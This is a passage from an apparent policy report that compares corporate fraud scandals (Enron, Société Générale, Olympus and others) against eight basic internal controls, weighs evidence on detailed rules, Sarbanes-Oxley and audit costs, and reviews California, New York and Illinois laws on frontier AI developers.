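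Owners and executives committed only 16% of the frauds, but their median loss was $475,000, compared with $125,000 for managers and $50,000 for other employees. Their frauds lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 for employees. Some of this must be because executives have access to more money. Examiners named management override as the main weakness in 20% of both executives' and employees' cases, so it explains less of the difference than one might expect. Poor tone at the top, at 20%, was much more distinctive of executives' frauds. Twelve percent of executives received no internal punishment, compared with 2% of employees.

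Segregation of duties forces a thief to find an accomplice, and many evidently do, since nearly half of the frauds involved two or more people. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more took part.

### Problem banks and false accounts

The Basel Committee based its 1998 framework partly on what supervisors had learned from banks that got into trouble. It sorted the control breakdowns into five types:

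- Managers failed to oversee the business, hold people accountable or build a strong control culture.
- The bank did not recognise or properly assess the risks of some of its activities.
- Key controls, such as segregation of duties, approvals and reconciliations, were absent or failed.
- Information did not pass between levels of management, and in particular, problems did not travel upwards.
- Audits and other monitoring were inadequate or ineffective.

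The Committee did not count how often each type occurred, so the list is not a ranking. It covers most of the eight basic controls and gives equal weight to missing signatures and bad news that never reached the top. It also includes poor risk assessment, which is not one of the eight. Barings had most of these problems at once.

The Committee has since studied technology failures at banks, and one of its cases shows that a bank's own internal controls, however good, may not prevent a loss of service. According to GRC Report, a trade publication, unsupervised changes to the cooling system at a data centre led to an emergency shutdown that disrupted several major banks.

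The best evidence on false accounts comes from *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a study that COSO sponsored. It covers every accounting enforcement release that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued from 1998 to 2007, and identifies 347 companies that the SEC accused of falsifying their accounts. The median misstatement or theft was about $12 million, but a few enormous cases raised the mean to nearly $400 million. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of the cases and the chief financial officer in 65%. It named at least one of the two in 89%, up from 83% in an earlier study of 1987 to 1997.

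These were allegations, and most of the companies and individuals neither admitted nor denied them. The SEC also has limited resources and may prefer cases it expects to win. Even so, 89% is a very high figure, and it is a serious problem for internal controls because the chief executive and the finance chief are usually responsible for running them.

This differs from ACFE's finding that executives committed only 16% of frauds. The main reason is that ACFE's cases are mostly thefts from a company, while the SEC's are mostly deceptions by a company. An accounts clerk can steal cash but has little reason to inflate group profits. Frontier developers face versions of both problems. An employee copying model weights is similar to theft from a company, and locks and second signatures are a natural defence. A chief executive hiding an alarming safety result from the board is closer to the SEC's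 cases, and defending against that requires people whom the chief executive cannot overrule.

### Société Générale and Olympus

None of these studies breaks its cases down by the eight basic controls. That breakdown requires detailed investigations of individual companies, and it helps to add two more scandals to the earlier five.

In January 2008, Société Générale, a large French bank, discovered unauthorised bets by a trader named Jérôme Kerviel that lost it €4.9 billion. In *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's own inspectors traced the fraud back to 2005. Kerviel bet on the direction of share indices and entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction, so that the risks appeared to cancel out. The inspectors counted 947 of these fictitious trades. He usually chose ones with a distant start date, which nobody would try to confirm until shortly before that date, then cancelled them before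 anyone checked and entered new ones. By 18 January 2008 he had built up a position of €49 billion on a desk with a risk limit of €125 million.

Kerviel's direct manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank left the job empty for two and a half months. During that time Kerviel approved the monthly earnings of his own main trading book. He had a €5.5 billion position in futures by the end of March. The new manager had no specific knowledge of trading and did not consult the database of daily trades. The inspectors believed that consulting it would have exposed the fraud. A trading assistant from an independent department, who was supposed to provide a first check on Kerviel, entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inspectors saw signs of collusion but left that question to the courts.

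*Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, an article on Risk.net, reports that the bank had 93 alerts and that staff accepted Kerviel's explanations too readily. The inspectors found that control staff had nearly always followed their procedures. But the staff did not systematically check beyond what a procedure required, and they did not think to tell their superiors about even very large anomalies unless a procedure required it. The bank had no procedure for checking cancelled trades. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, also on Risk.net, reports that the accounting firm PwC found the bank had not given its control departments enough resources to match the growth in trading.

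Kerviel was also reluctant to take holidays. A senior manager raised this with him four times and accepted his excuses. Many banks insist on holidays because a colleague covering for an absent trader may find something the trader has been hiding.

Olympus, a Japanese camera and endoscope maker, hid investment losses for more than a decade. It began speculating in 1985, and by 2003 it had moved ¥117.7 billion of losses off its books, according to The Japan Times' *Olympus must clean up its act* (2011). An outside panel of lawyers and an accountant concluded that a few executives had run the scheme in secret under the leadership of top management. The panel regarded the board as a facade, according to the Foreign Policy Association's *3rd party panel calls Olympus management rotten*. The executives involved included a former internal auditor. City A.M.'s *Snapshot of a Scandal* quotes the panel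 as saying that anyone who objected "had to be prepared to be kicked out of the company". Olympus did oust Michael Woodford, the president who raised suspicions about its transactions.

### Seven scandals against eight controls

The table below scores all seven companies. The scores are our own and rest on judgement, and another reader of the same investigations would change some of them. They use five categories:

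- **Absent:** the company did not have the control in the part of the business that mattered.
- **Not carried out:** the control existed, at least on paper, but people skipped it or did it badly.
- **Overridden:** senior people set the control aside, corrupted it or punished those who used it.
- **Worked:** the control detected the problem, even if it did so late or managers ignored the result.
- **A dash:** the investigators did not address the control, or there is too little in the published findings to score it.

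| Control | FTX | Enron | WorldCom | Barings | Wirecard | Société Générale | Olympus | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation of duties | Absent | Not carried out | Overridden | Absent | Absent | Not carried out | – | 6 |
| Approval of exceptional actions | Absent | Not carried out | Overridden | Not carried out | Not carried out | Not carried out | – | 6 |
| Route for bad news | Overridden | Not carried out | Not carried out | – | – | Not carried out | Overridden | 5 |
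| Complete records | Absent | – | Absent | – | Absent | Not carried out | – | 4 |
| Informed, independent board | Absent | Not carried out | Not carried out | – | – | – | Not carried out | 4 |
| Reconciliation | Absent | – | – | Absent | Absent | Worked | – | 3 |
| Limited access | Absent | – | – | – | – | Absent | – | 2 |
| Internal audit | Absent | – | Worked | Worked | – | – | Overridden | 2 |

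Segregation of duties and approval of exceptional actions failed most often, six times each. The route for bad news failed five times, complete records and the board four times each, reconciliation three times, and limited access and internal audit twice each.

Some scores were hard to decide. Enron's unsigned approval forms could count as a failure of records as well as approval, but we counted each finding only once, under the control it fitted best. We scored internal audit at Barings as "worked" because the auditors identified the central weakness six months before the collapse, although the bank did nothing about it. We gave reconciliation at Société Générale the same score because comparisons between trading and accounting records revealed anomalies in April and May 2007, and a check on capital requirements later led to the fraud's discovery. Both could reasonably be scored as failures,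 which would raise reconciliation to four failures and internal audit to three but leave the top three places unchanged.

Wirecard's whistleblowing channel has a dash because KPMG learned only that no relevant reports came in during KPMG's investigation. Staff may have known nothing, or they may not have trusted the channel. FTX had no internal audit function, according to Ray's interim report. The Olympus row draws on press accounts of the panel's findings, so its dashes are weaker evidence that the panel had nothing to report.

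Two accounting scandals that we did not score show how easily the lower part of the ranking could change. Parmalat, an Italian dairy group that collapsed in 2003, claimed to have almost €4 billion in a Bank of America account that did not exist. The chairman of Satyam, an Indian outsourcing company, confessed in 2009 that about $1 billion of its reported cash was fictitious. If we counted both as failures of reconciliation, the count for that control would rise to five, equal to the count for the route for bad news. HealthSouth, an American hospital company that we also did not score, fits the pattern of executive involvement in the COSO-sponsored study, because five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its fraud.

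A more serious problem is that almost every control investigators discussed had failed. Of the 56 cells in the table, 32 show failures, 3 show controls that worked, and 21 are dashes. The order therefore mostly reflects how often investigators had something to report about a control. Limited access ranks near the bottom because it was an issue in only two cases, but it failed in both. The fraud at Enron, for example, didn't require anyone to steal a password. A developer whose most valuable asset is a file that someone can copy should give access much more weight than the ranking does.

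How the controls failed may be more useful to know than their ranking. In 14 of the failures the control was absent, but 7 of those were at FTX. At the other six companies, people failed to carry out an existing control in 13 cases, the control was absent in 7, and senior people overrode it in 4. These six were large, established companies that had most of the right procedures. Anyone checking a similar company would miss most of these failures by asking only whether a control existed.

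### Did surviving companies have better controls?

All of this evidence comes from companies where something went wrong. Investigators rarely spend months examining a healthy company, so nobody knows how many healthy companies would look equally bad. If most healthy companies also ignore their approval forms, ignored forms do not explain why Enron collapsed.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 10,000 companies collapse, and that 90 of those 100 lacked a particular control.

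Now suppose that 5,940 of the 9,900 survivors (60%) also lacked the control. In total, 6,030 companies lacked it and 90 of them collapsed, a risk of about 1.5%. Of the 3,970 companies that had the control, 10 collapsed, a risk of about 0.25%. Lacking the control therefore multiplies the risk about sixfold.

If 85% of survivors lacked it instead, the risk of collapse would be about 1.06% without the control and 0.67% with it, so companies without it would be only about 1.6 times as likely to collapse. If 90% of survivors lacked it, the risks would be equal. In each case, investigators would find that 90% of the collapsed companies lacked the control, so they would also have to look at the survivors to learn whether it matters. Even a sixfold difference might have another cause, such as reckless managers who neglect controls and also take foolish risks.

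Beasley and colleagues paired 203 of the companies accused of fraud with similar companies that had no known fraud, and compared what each had disclosed about its board and management. The differences were small. Of the fraud companies, 95% had an audit committee, compared with 98% of the others, and these committees met an average of 3.5 and 3.7 times a year, respectively. Outside directors made up 60% of the board at the fraud companies and 63% at the others. Among the fraud companies, 32% disclosed that they had an internal audit function, compared with 29% of the others. Boards at the fraud companies met more often, perhaps because many of these companies were in financial trouble.

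Ten of the 203 fraud companies had no audit committee, compared with four of the companies without fraud. Lacking a committee was two and a half times as common among the fraud companies, but it could help explain at most ten of the frauds, because the other 193 had one. The Journal of Accountancy (1999) reports that in the earlier study, which covered 1987 to 1997, a quarter of the fraud companies had no audit committee, and most of the committees that existed met about once a year. As audit committees became nearly universal, investors could no longer learn much from whether a company had one.

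Some differences were larger. From just before the fraud until it ended, 26% of the fraud companies changed their outside auditor, compared with 12% of the others over the same period. Fraud companies were also somewhat more likely to disclose deals with insiders or their associates (79% against 71%). Managers made up 30% of the board at fraud companies and 25% at the others. This gap was statistically significant, but it largely disappeared among frauds that began between 2001 and 2004. That later group had only 52 pairs, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

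These results do not show that boards are useless, because the study counted directors and meetings but could not measure whether anyone at the meetings asked a difficult question. Enron's audit committee would have scored well on such a count. The study does suggest that outsiders learn little from a company's list of committees. The study provides almost no evidence on the two controls at the top of the ranking, because companies do not publish who approves or records their payments.

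ACFE's survey comes closer to these everyday controls. It compares the median loss at organisations that had a control with the loss at those that did not. All 18 controls in the survey went with lower losses, by 37% on average. Seven of them are close to the basic controls:

| Control | Victims that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% |
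| Proactive monitoring of data | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% |
| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
| Internal audit team | 80% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
| Independent audit committee | 69% | $100,000 | $125,000 | 20% |

Controls that require someone to look at what people are actually doing show the largest differences. Surprise audits were also associated with a median duration of 8 months, compared with 16 months without them. Permanent structures such as an audit committee show smaller differences, which fits what Beasley and colleagues found.

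The survey covered only organisations that had suffered a fraud, so its figures may show that controls reduce the damage but not that they make fraud less likely. Organisations that have one control also tend to have others, so the percentages can't be added together, and some of the apparent effect of surprise audits may come from other things those organisations did. The examiners are not neutral either, since about a fifth of them were internal auditors and many of the rest investigate fraud for a living.

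A comparison between victims with and without a hotline is also partly a comparison between large and small organisations. Organisations with fewer than 100 employees are much less likely to have these controls. Only 24% of them had a hotline, for example, compared with 85% of larger organisations, and 38% had an internal audit department, compared with 92%. The small organisations also had the highest median loss, at $126,000.

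ACFE's figures allow a rough check on how much this matters. It divides organisations into four size groups, whose median losses range from $100,000 to $126,000. If a control made no difference within any group, the median losses with and without it should both fall inside that range. The medians for an independent audit committee do ($100,000 with one and $125,000 without), so size alone could explain that gap. The medians for management review ($84,000 with it and $186,000 without) fall well outside the range on both sides, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Good management might, since good managers are probably more likely both to review their staff's work and to limit fraud in other ways.

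## Do detailed rules crowd out basic controls?

Enron had to follow American accounting standards, some of them extremely detailed, and bank supervisors oversaw Barings and Société Générale. Rules did not prevent the scandals at these companies, but a stronger criticism is that detailed rules weaken basic controls, which could happen in three ways. People may design transactions that follow a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. Compliance may take up staff and attention that the controls need. Checking may also turn into paperwork, so that everyone accepts a complete file whether or not the work it records was done.

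### Engineering around the 3% test

A special-purpose entity is a company or partnership with a narrow task, such as owning one building. A company that controls another normally has to add the other's assets and debts to its own balance sheet. In the 1990s American accountants allowed an exception for special-purpose entities that met two conditions, described in the Powers report on Enron. An independent owner had to control the entity, and that owner had to invest equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets and keep the money at risk throughout. The SEC's staff regarded 3% as a minimum, and the right figure was supposed to depend on the circumstances, but Enron's finance staff treated 3% as the target.

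Suppose a company sells $100 million of assets to such an entity, which pays with $97 million of bank loans and $3 million from an outside investor. If the investor controls the entity and could really lose the $3 million, the company records a sale and leaves the $97 million of debt off its balance sheet. If the investor puts in $100,000 less and bank loans cover the difference, the company has to report all the assets and $97.1 million of debt on its balance sheet.

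Now suppose the company has guaranteed the bank loans, and the assets fall in value to $80 million. The investor loses $3 million and the company has to pay the other $17 million, so it bears 85% of the loss on assets it has officially sold.

Enron's first important attempt to use the test went badly wrong. In 1997 it needed a new partner for an investment fund called JEDI to keep the fund's debts off its own balance sheet. Its finance staff set up an entity called Chewco to buy the old partner's share for $383 million. Three per cent of that was about $11.5 million, which no outside investor would provide. Michael Kopper, the Enron employee who ran Chewco, put in about $125,000. Barclays supplied the remaining $11.4 million under documents that let the bank call the money a loan while Enron called it equity. Powers noted that such an arrangement was not unusual at the time.

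But Barclays wanted security, so JEDI wired $6.6 million in cash to reserve accounts pledged to the bank. That part of the money was no longer at risk, so at most $4.9 million still counted, or about 1.3% of the purchase price. Enron nevertheless kept Chewco and JEDI off its balance sheet until 2001. When it corrected the accounts, it had to add $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 alone.

Chewco broke the rule rather than exploiting a loophole in it. Powers could not establish whether the cause was carelessness or self-interest. The Enron officer who authorised the $6.6 million transfer was among those who said they did not remember it. Arthur Andersen's chief executive testified that the firm knew a bank had provided the $11.4 million but did not know that cash secured the money. An independent reviewer who compared the bank documents with the accounting treatment could have found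 the problem, so Chewco is also a case of a missing basic control.

The first of the Raptors, the entities that supposedly insured Enron against falls in its investments, was designed much more skillfully. One of Fastow's partnerships, LJM2, invested $30 million as the outside owner. Under an unwritten understanding, the entity would insure nothing until LJM2 had received at least $41 million. To provide that money, Enron paid the entity $41 million for an option that would pay out if Enron's own share price fell. The entity then passed the $41 million to LJM2, which had therefore recovered its investment and made $11 million before the insurance began. Accountants classed the payment as profit on the investment rather than repayment of it, so the original $30 million still counted as equity at risk.

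Andersen wanted the 3% calculation repeated each time the entity signed a contract with Enron. Enron's staff needed only one calculation because they dated all the contracts 3 August 2000, although they had agreed many of them only in mid-September. Shares in Avici Systems, one of the insured investments, peaked at $162.50 on 3 August and had fallen to about $95 by mid-September. The earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses in its quarterly accounts, though Powers found no direct evidence of why anyone had picked it. Notes from the board's finance committee, which recommended the first Raptor, describe it accurately: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility."

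The Enron documents are strong evidence that people structure deals to just meet a numerical threshold, but weaker evidence that the threshold displaced a control. A vaguer test of who really bore the risk would have depended on the judgement of Andersen, which billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and Fastow partnership deals. The threshold also helped to expose Enron, because accountants who re-examined Chewco in 2001 could show that it had fallen short of the required 3%, and Enron had to correct several years of accounts.

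### The SEC staff's study of accounting rules

After Enron, Congress asked whether American accounting had too many rules of this kind. *Study Pursuant to Section 108(d) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, the SEC staff's July 2003 response, concluded that numerical tests and exceptions gave companies a "roadmap" for avoiding the purpose of a standard. Each exception also led companies to ask for more guidance, and the guidance on derivatives alone had passed 800 pages.

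Their main example was mergers. Until 2001 a company could use a favourable accounting method, pooling of interests, if the deal met twelve criteria. One was that the buyer acquire at least 90% of the other company in exchange for shares, so a purchase of 89% did not qualify. The staff imagined a buyer paying $1,000 for a company with a book value of $400 and annual profits of $300. Under pooling, the buyer reported the full $300. Under the ordinary method, it had to deduct the extra $600 from profits over six years, at $100 a year, which reduced the reported annual profit to $200. The cash was identical under both methods, yet companies spent money and effort to qualify for pooling.

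The staff recommended standards that state an objective, give enough guidance to apply it, make few exceptions and avoid percentage tests. They opposed replacing rules with broad principles alone because they thought accountants would apply such principles inconsistently and regulators would struggle to enforce them. They also thought less detailed rules needed stronger controls, and expected the recommended standards to work less well without the tougher oversight of managers and auditors that Congress had just introduced.

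The study is a policy argument with good examples. It acknowledges that nobody could test the proposal directly before adopting it and that the costs and benefits were extremely hard to measure.

IAS Plus' *FASB response on principles-based accounting* (2004) reports that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the American standards, agreed with the recommendations. It had already replaced the 3% test in January 2003 with an approach that looks at who would absorb most of an entity's losses, although it kept a presumption that equity below 10% is too little. But companies had requested some of the detail they complain about. Accounting Today's *FASB considers next move to principles-based acc'ting* reported FASB's warning that attitudes could take several years to change because companies kept asking for exceptions.

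### Staff time and attention

The best-known case against complicated regulation is *The dog and the frisbee*, by two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros (2012). They observed that a dog catches a frisbee by keeping the angle of its gaze roughly constant, without solving any equations, and argued that regulators should also prefer simple rules when they cannot know the odds of future events. A complicated model has many numbers to estimate, and when there is little history to estimate them from, the model ends up fitted to chance events that won't predict the future.

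International bank rules grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010. In 1980 Britain had one financial regulator for roughly every 11,000 people working in finance, and by 2011 it had one for every 300. The forms British banks filled in had grown from about 150 entries in 1974 to more than 7,500.

Haldane and Madouros tested their argument on two measures of a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The simple one, the leverage ratio, divides capital by total assets. The complicated one, the risk-weighted ratio, counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones, using weights that large banks partly calculate with their own models. A bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. If half the assets are government bonds with a weight of zero and the rest count in full, its risk-weighted ratio is 8%.

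In a sample of about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006, 37 failed or needed government help in the financial crisis. These 37 had entered the crisis with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than those of the other banks, a statistically significant gap, while the risk-weighted ratios of the two groups did not differ significantly. By contrast, among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed, the risk-weighted ratio helped to predict failure and the leverage ratio did not.

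Haldane and Madouros suggested that complicated measures may work better for simple banks. They also gave an explanation that is less favorable to their argument. American banks already had to meet a leverage limit, and may have responded by buying riskier assets. If so, the simple ratio predicted failure well among the large banks partly because fewer of them had been managing their business to satisfy it. They took this objection seriously enough to suggest putting the two measures on a more equal footing. They also accepted that simpler rules require experienced supervisors, who are scarce because a full crisis cycle may last longer than many careers.

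Kwak (2012), a commentator on financial regulation, described the wider dispute as one between people who think simple rules are easier to monitor and harder to game and people who think a complicated world needs complicated rules. He thought the two sides had mostly argued about broad principles. Haldane and Madouros did supply data, but the data compare one numerical rule with another. A leverage limit is still a threshold, and it does not stop a trader from keeping the books on his own trades.

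Their argument about attention bears more directly on crowding out. They suggested that supervisors who had to monitor many small risks may have overlooked the ones that could destroy a bank, much as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary treatment. This is plausible, but they did not measure how supervisors spent their time. They cited an estimate that new international rules would require up to 200 full-time jobs at a midsize European bank, and calculated that this implied more than 70,000 jobs across Europe. That is a large cost, but a bank could hire 200 compliance officers without taking anyone away from internal audit.

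### Auditing as ritual

*The Audit Society* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, is the classic account of how checking becomes paperwork. It describes Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors could not watch the work in all these places, so they increasingly examined each organisation's own systems for controlling it. To pass such an audit, an organisation needs documents that an auditor can inspect.

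Power described two ways this can go wrong. In what he called decoupling, a few staff produce the documents and everyone else works as before. In colonisation, people change their work to suit the measurements, for example when a university department chooses research that will score well. Either way, the audit reassures the public without necessarily showing that the service is any good. A failed audit seldom discredits auditing, because people blame the particular auditor and ask for more audits.

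The approval sheets at Enron and the routine checks at Société Générale fit Power's description well, but they were basic controls that had become rituals. A second signature can turn into paperwork as easily as a 3% test, and perhaps more easily, since it requires no calculation. Power was also interpreting how institutions behave, and he did not compare organisations with more and fewer rules. His argument supports testing whether people carry out their controls, but it gives little reason to expect that shorter rulebooks would make them do so.

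### When precise rules work better

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, contributed most to the economic case for detailed rules. His *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, as with a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Rules therefore cost more to write, and standards cost more each time they are applied.

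Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $1,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $10,000 to apply. The rule saves $9,000 per case, so it recovers the extra $900,000 after 100 cases. The rule is far cheaper for something that happens thousands of times a year, but if it happens twice a decade, and differently each time, it makes more sense to use a standard and judge the facts when a case arises. Precise rules also make compliance more likely, because people can more easily find out what the law requires.

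Kaplow also distinguished precision from complexity. A rule can be very simple, and a standard can require a court to weigh dozens of factors. Critics who complain about "rules" often mean complicated ones.

Many basic controls work best as precise, simple rules. "Two people must approve every copy of the model weights" is easier to follow and check than "take appropriate care of the weights", and it covers something that may happen every week. Deciding whether an unfamiliar model is too dangerous to release is closer to Kaplow's rare and varied case. The 3% test shows a limit of the calculation, however, because Enron's finance staff kept inventing new transactions to fit the rule instead of applying it to existing ones.

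### Laws that require basic controls

The United States has required basic controls by law for almost fifty years. In the 1970s, more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable or illegal payments, many of which their books had concealed. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. The Act is famous for banning bribery of foreign officials, but it also tells companies with publicly traded securities to keep accurate records "in reasonable detail" and to maintain internal accounting controls. Those controls must give reasonable assurance that:

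- staff carry out transactions only as management has authorised;
- they record transactions well enough to prepare proper accounts and keep track of assets;
- nobody gets access to assets without management's authorisation;
- someone compares the recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals and acts on any difference.

These match four of the eight basic controls: approval, records, limited access and reconciliation. The provision contains no numerical thresholds and relies on the word "reasonable" throughout.

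The Act already applied to Enron and WorldCom, yet WorldCom's accountants made accounting entries of hundreds of millions of dollars with only an email as support. The Act required controls, but it did not require an outsider to test them every year and publish the result.

Congress tried to fix this with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they are responsible for the controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant flaws and any fraud by managers. Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's financial controls every year. Management cannot call them effective if it finds a material weakness, which is a flaw serious enough that the controls might miss a major misstatement. Section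 404(b) requires the outside auditor to test the controls and give its own opinion, though many smaller companies are exempt.

Here Congress used detailed law to strengthen basic controls rather than crowd them out. But the new requirement soon drew the same complaint. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reports GAO findings that accountants at smaller companies spent as much as 90% of their time on compliance in the Act's early years. Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth over $1 billion. In 2007 the American audit regulator revised its standard for these audits, partly to remove procedures it considered unnecessary.

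Cunningham (2025), of the University of Delaware, told Congress that section 404(b) should be reassessed and that accurate accounts should come first. He argued that companies now put too much into controls at the expense of the accounts, and that "compliance is not the same as accuracy" (quoted in Thomson Reuters, *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*). On this view, the control requirement itself crowds out the work of keeping accurate accounts.

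### The costs and benefits of section 404

Audit fees are the easiest cost to measure. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) followed 96 companies from 2019 to 2023 and found that fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption from outside testing. They generally levelled off a year later. The sample was too small to represent all listed companies, and audit fees don't include the time of a company's own staff. At the congressional hearing where Cunningham testified, Arcutis, a maker of skin treatments founded in 2016, said that section 404(b) had cost it $11 million so far.

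Compliance may have indirect costs too. Allen (2025) presented research to the hearing suggesting that section 404(b) makes young companies invest less in innovation and produce less of it. The SEC had let companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares delay compliance, and Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies on either side of that threshold. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as the law intended, but compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall.

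Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) found that companies below the $75 million threshold invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders than comparable companies, which suggests that some were trying to stay small enough to avoid the requirement. A law about basic controls still has to define who must obey it, and companies can structure themselves around that definition, as Enron did with the 3% rule.

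The benefits are harder to measure because they include frauds that did not happen. Schneider Downs, an accounting firm, makes this point and cites research by Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017). They studied small companies exempt from outside testing between 2007 and 2014 and estimated how many had weak controls but reported them as effective. The exemption saved these companies about $388 million in audit fees. But they estimated that the companies lost $719 million in earnings because they left weaknesses uncorrected, and that share prices were slow to reflect a further $935 million of bad news.

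These figures support outside testing, but they should not be added together. The $935 million is mostly a transfer from people who bought shares too early to people who sold them. The $719 million is a real loss if weak controls caused the poor earnings, but bad management may have caused both.

GAO also examined 100 companies that had to correct published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Among the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59%). With so few companies, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Every company in the sample had made a serious error, so the sample cannot show whether the exemption makes errors more likely.

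In May 2026 the SEC proposed to cut back outside auditors' testing of financial controls, requiring it only at companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and five years of public reporting. The SEC expects this to exempt another 26.7% of the companies that report to it, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings* explains that every newly listed company would be exempt for its first five years. This would include a newly listed frontier developer of any size. Management would still have to assess the company's financial controls. Even the full requirement covers only financial reporting, so a developer could pass it with its model weights badly protected.

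### How strong is the case for crowding out?

The evidence is strongest for engineering around rules, because investigators found the contracts, dates and payments. But Enron's staff defeated the purpose of an accounting rule, and they succeeded because the people who should have checked the deals did not. Detailed rules do take up staff time, sometimes a lot of it, but the most direct figures are for a law that itself requires controls, and no study cited here shows a company neglecting its basic controls because detailed rules kept it busy. Paperwork replaced real checking at Enron and Société Générale, but nobody has shown that longer rulebooks were the reason.

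Sarbanes-Oxley is fairly good evidence that detailed law and basic controls need not compete. Its testing requirement probably improved controls at some companies, though it was expensive for small ones. For AI governance, it is therefore more useful to ask what the rules require than how long they are. A capability threshold resembles the 3% test in that a developer may have good commercial reasons to end up just below it. Someone independent needs to check the measurement, including how the developer ran the test and what it left out.

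## How much of AI regulation concerns basic controls?

Basic controls account for about a fifth to a half of the duties that three American states place on large frontier developers. California and Illinois protect staff who report problems, and Illinois will also require an outside audit. None of the three states requires reconciliation or segregation of duties. Segregation of duties was one of the two controls that failed most often in the corporate scandals. The developers' own safety frameworks vary widely, and some hardly cover governance.

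### Three state laws

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The act took effect in January 2026. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

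A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights. The framework deals with catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

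The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, and 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger.

SB 53 leaves most of the substance to developers. They must address capability thresholds in their frameworks, but the law doesn't set any. Similarly, a developer must describe how it secures its model weights but doesn't have to require a second person's approval or keep an access log. If it commits in its framework to having two people approve every copy of the weights, breaking that commitment is a violation, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If it commits only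 to following appropriate security standards, there is much less to enforce, so the penalty gives developers a reason to promise less.

Under the reporting duty, theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered its weights had been stolen would not have to report the theft on that ground alone. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

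New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

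The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists the same ten framework topics as SB 53, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The Act has no section on whistleblowers. It puts a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, in charge of implementation, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. Bank supervisors routinely deal with segregation of duties and internal audit, so New York may use regulation to add basic controls that its legislature left out.

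The newest of these laws is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three state laws very similar in scope and substance, with the main exception of a yearly independent audit that Illinois will require from 2028.

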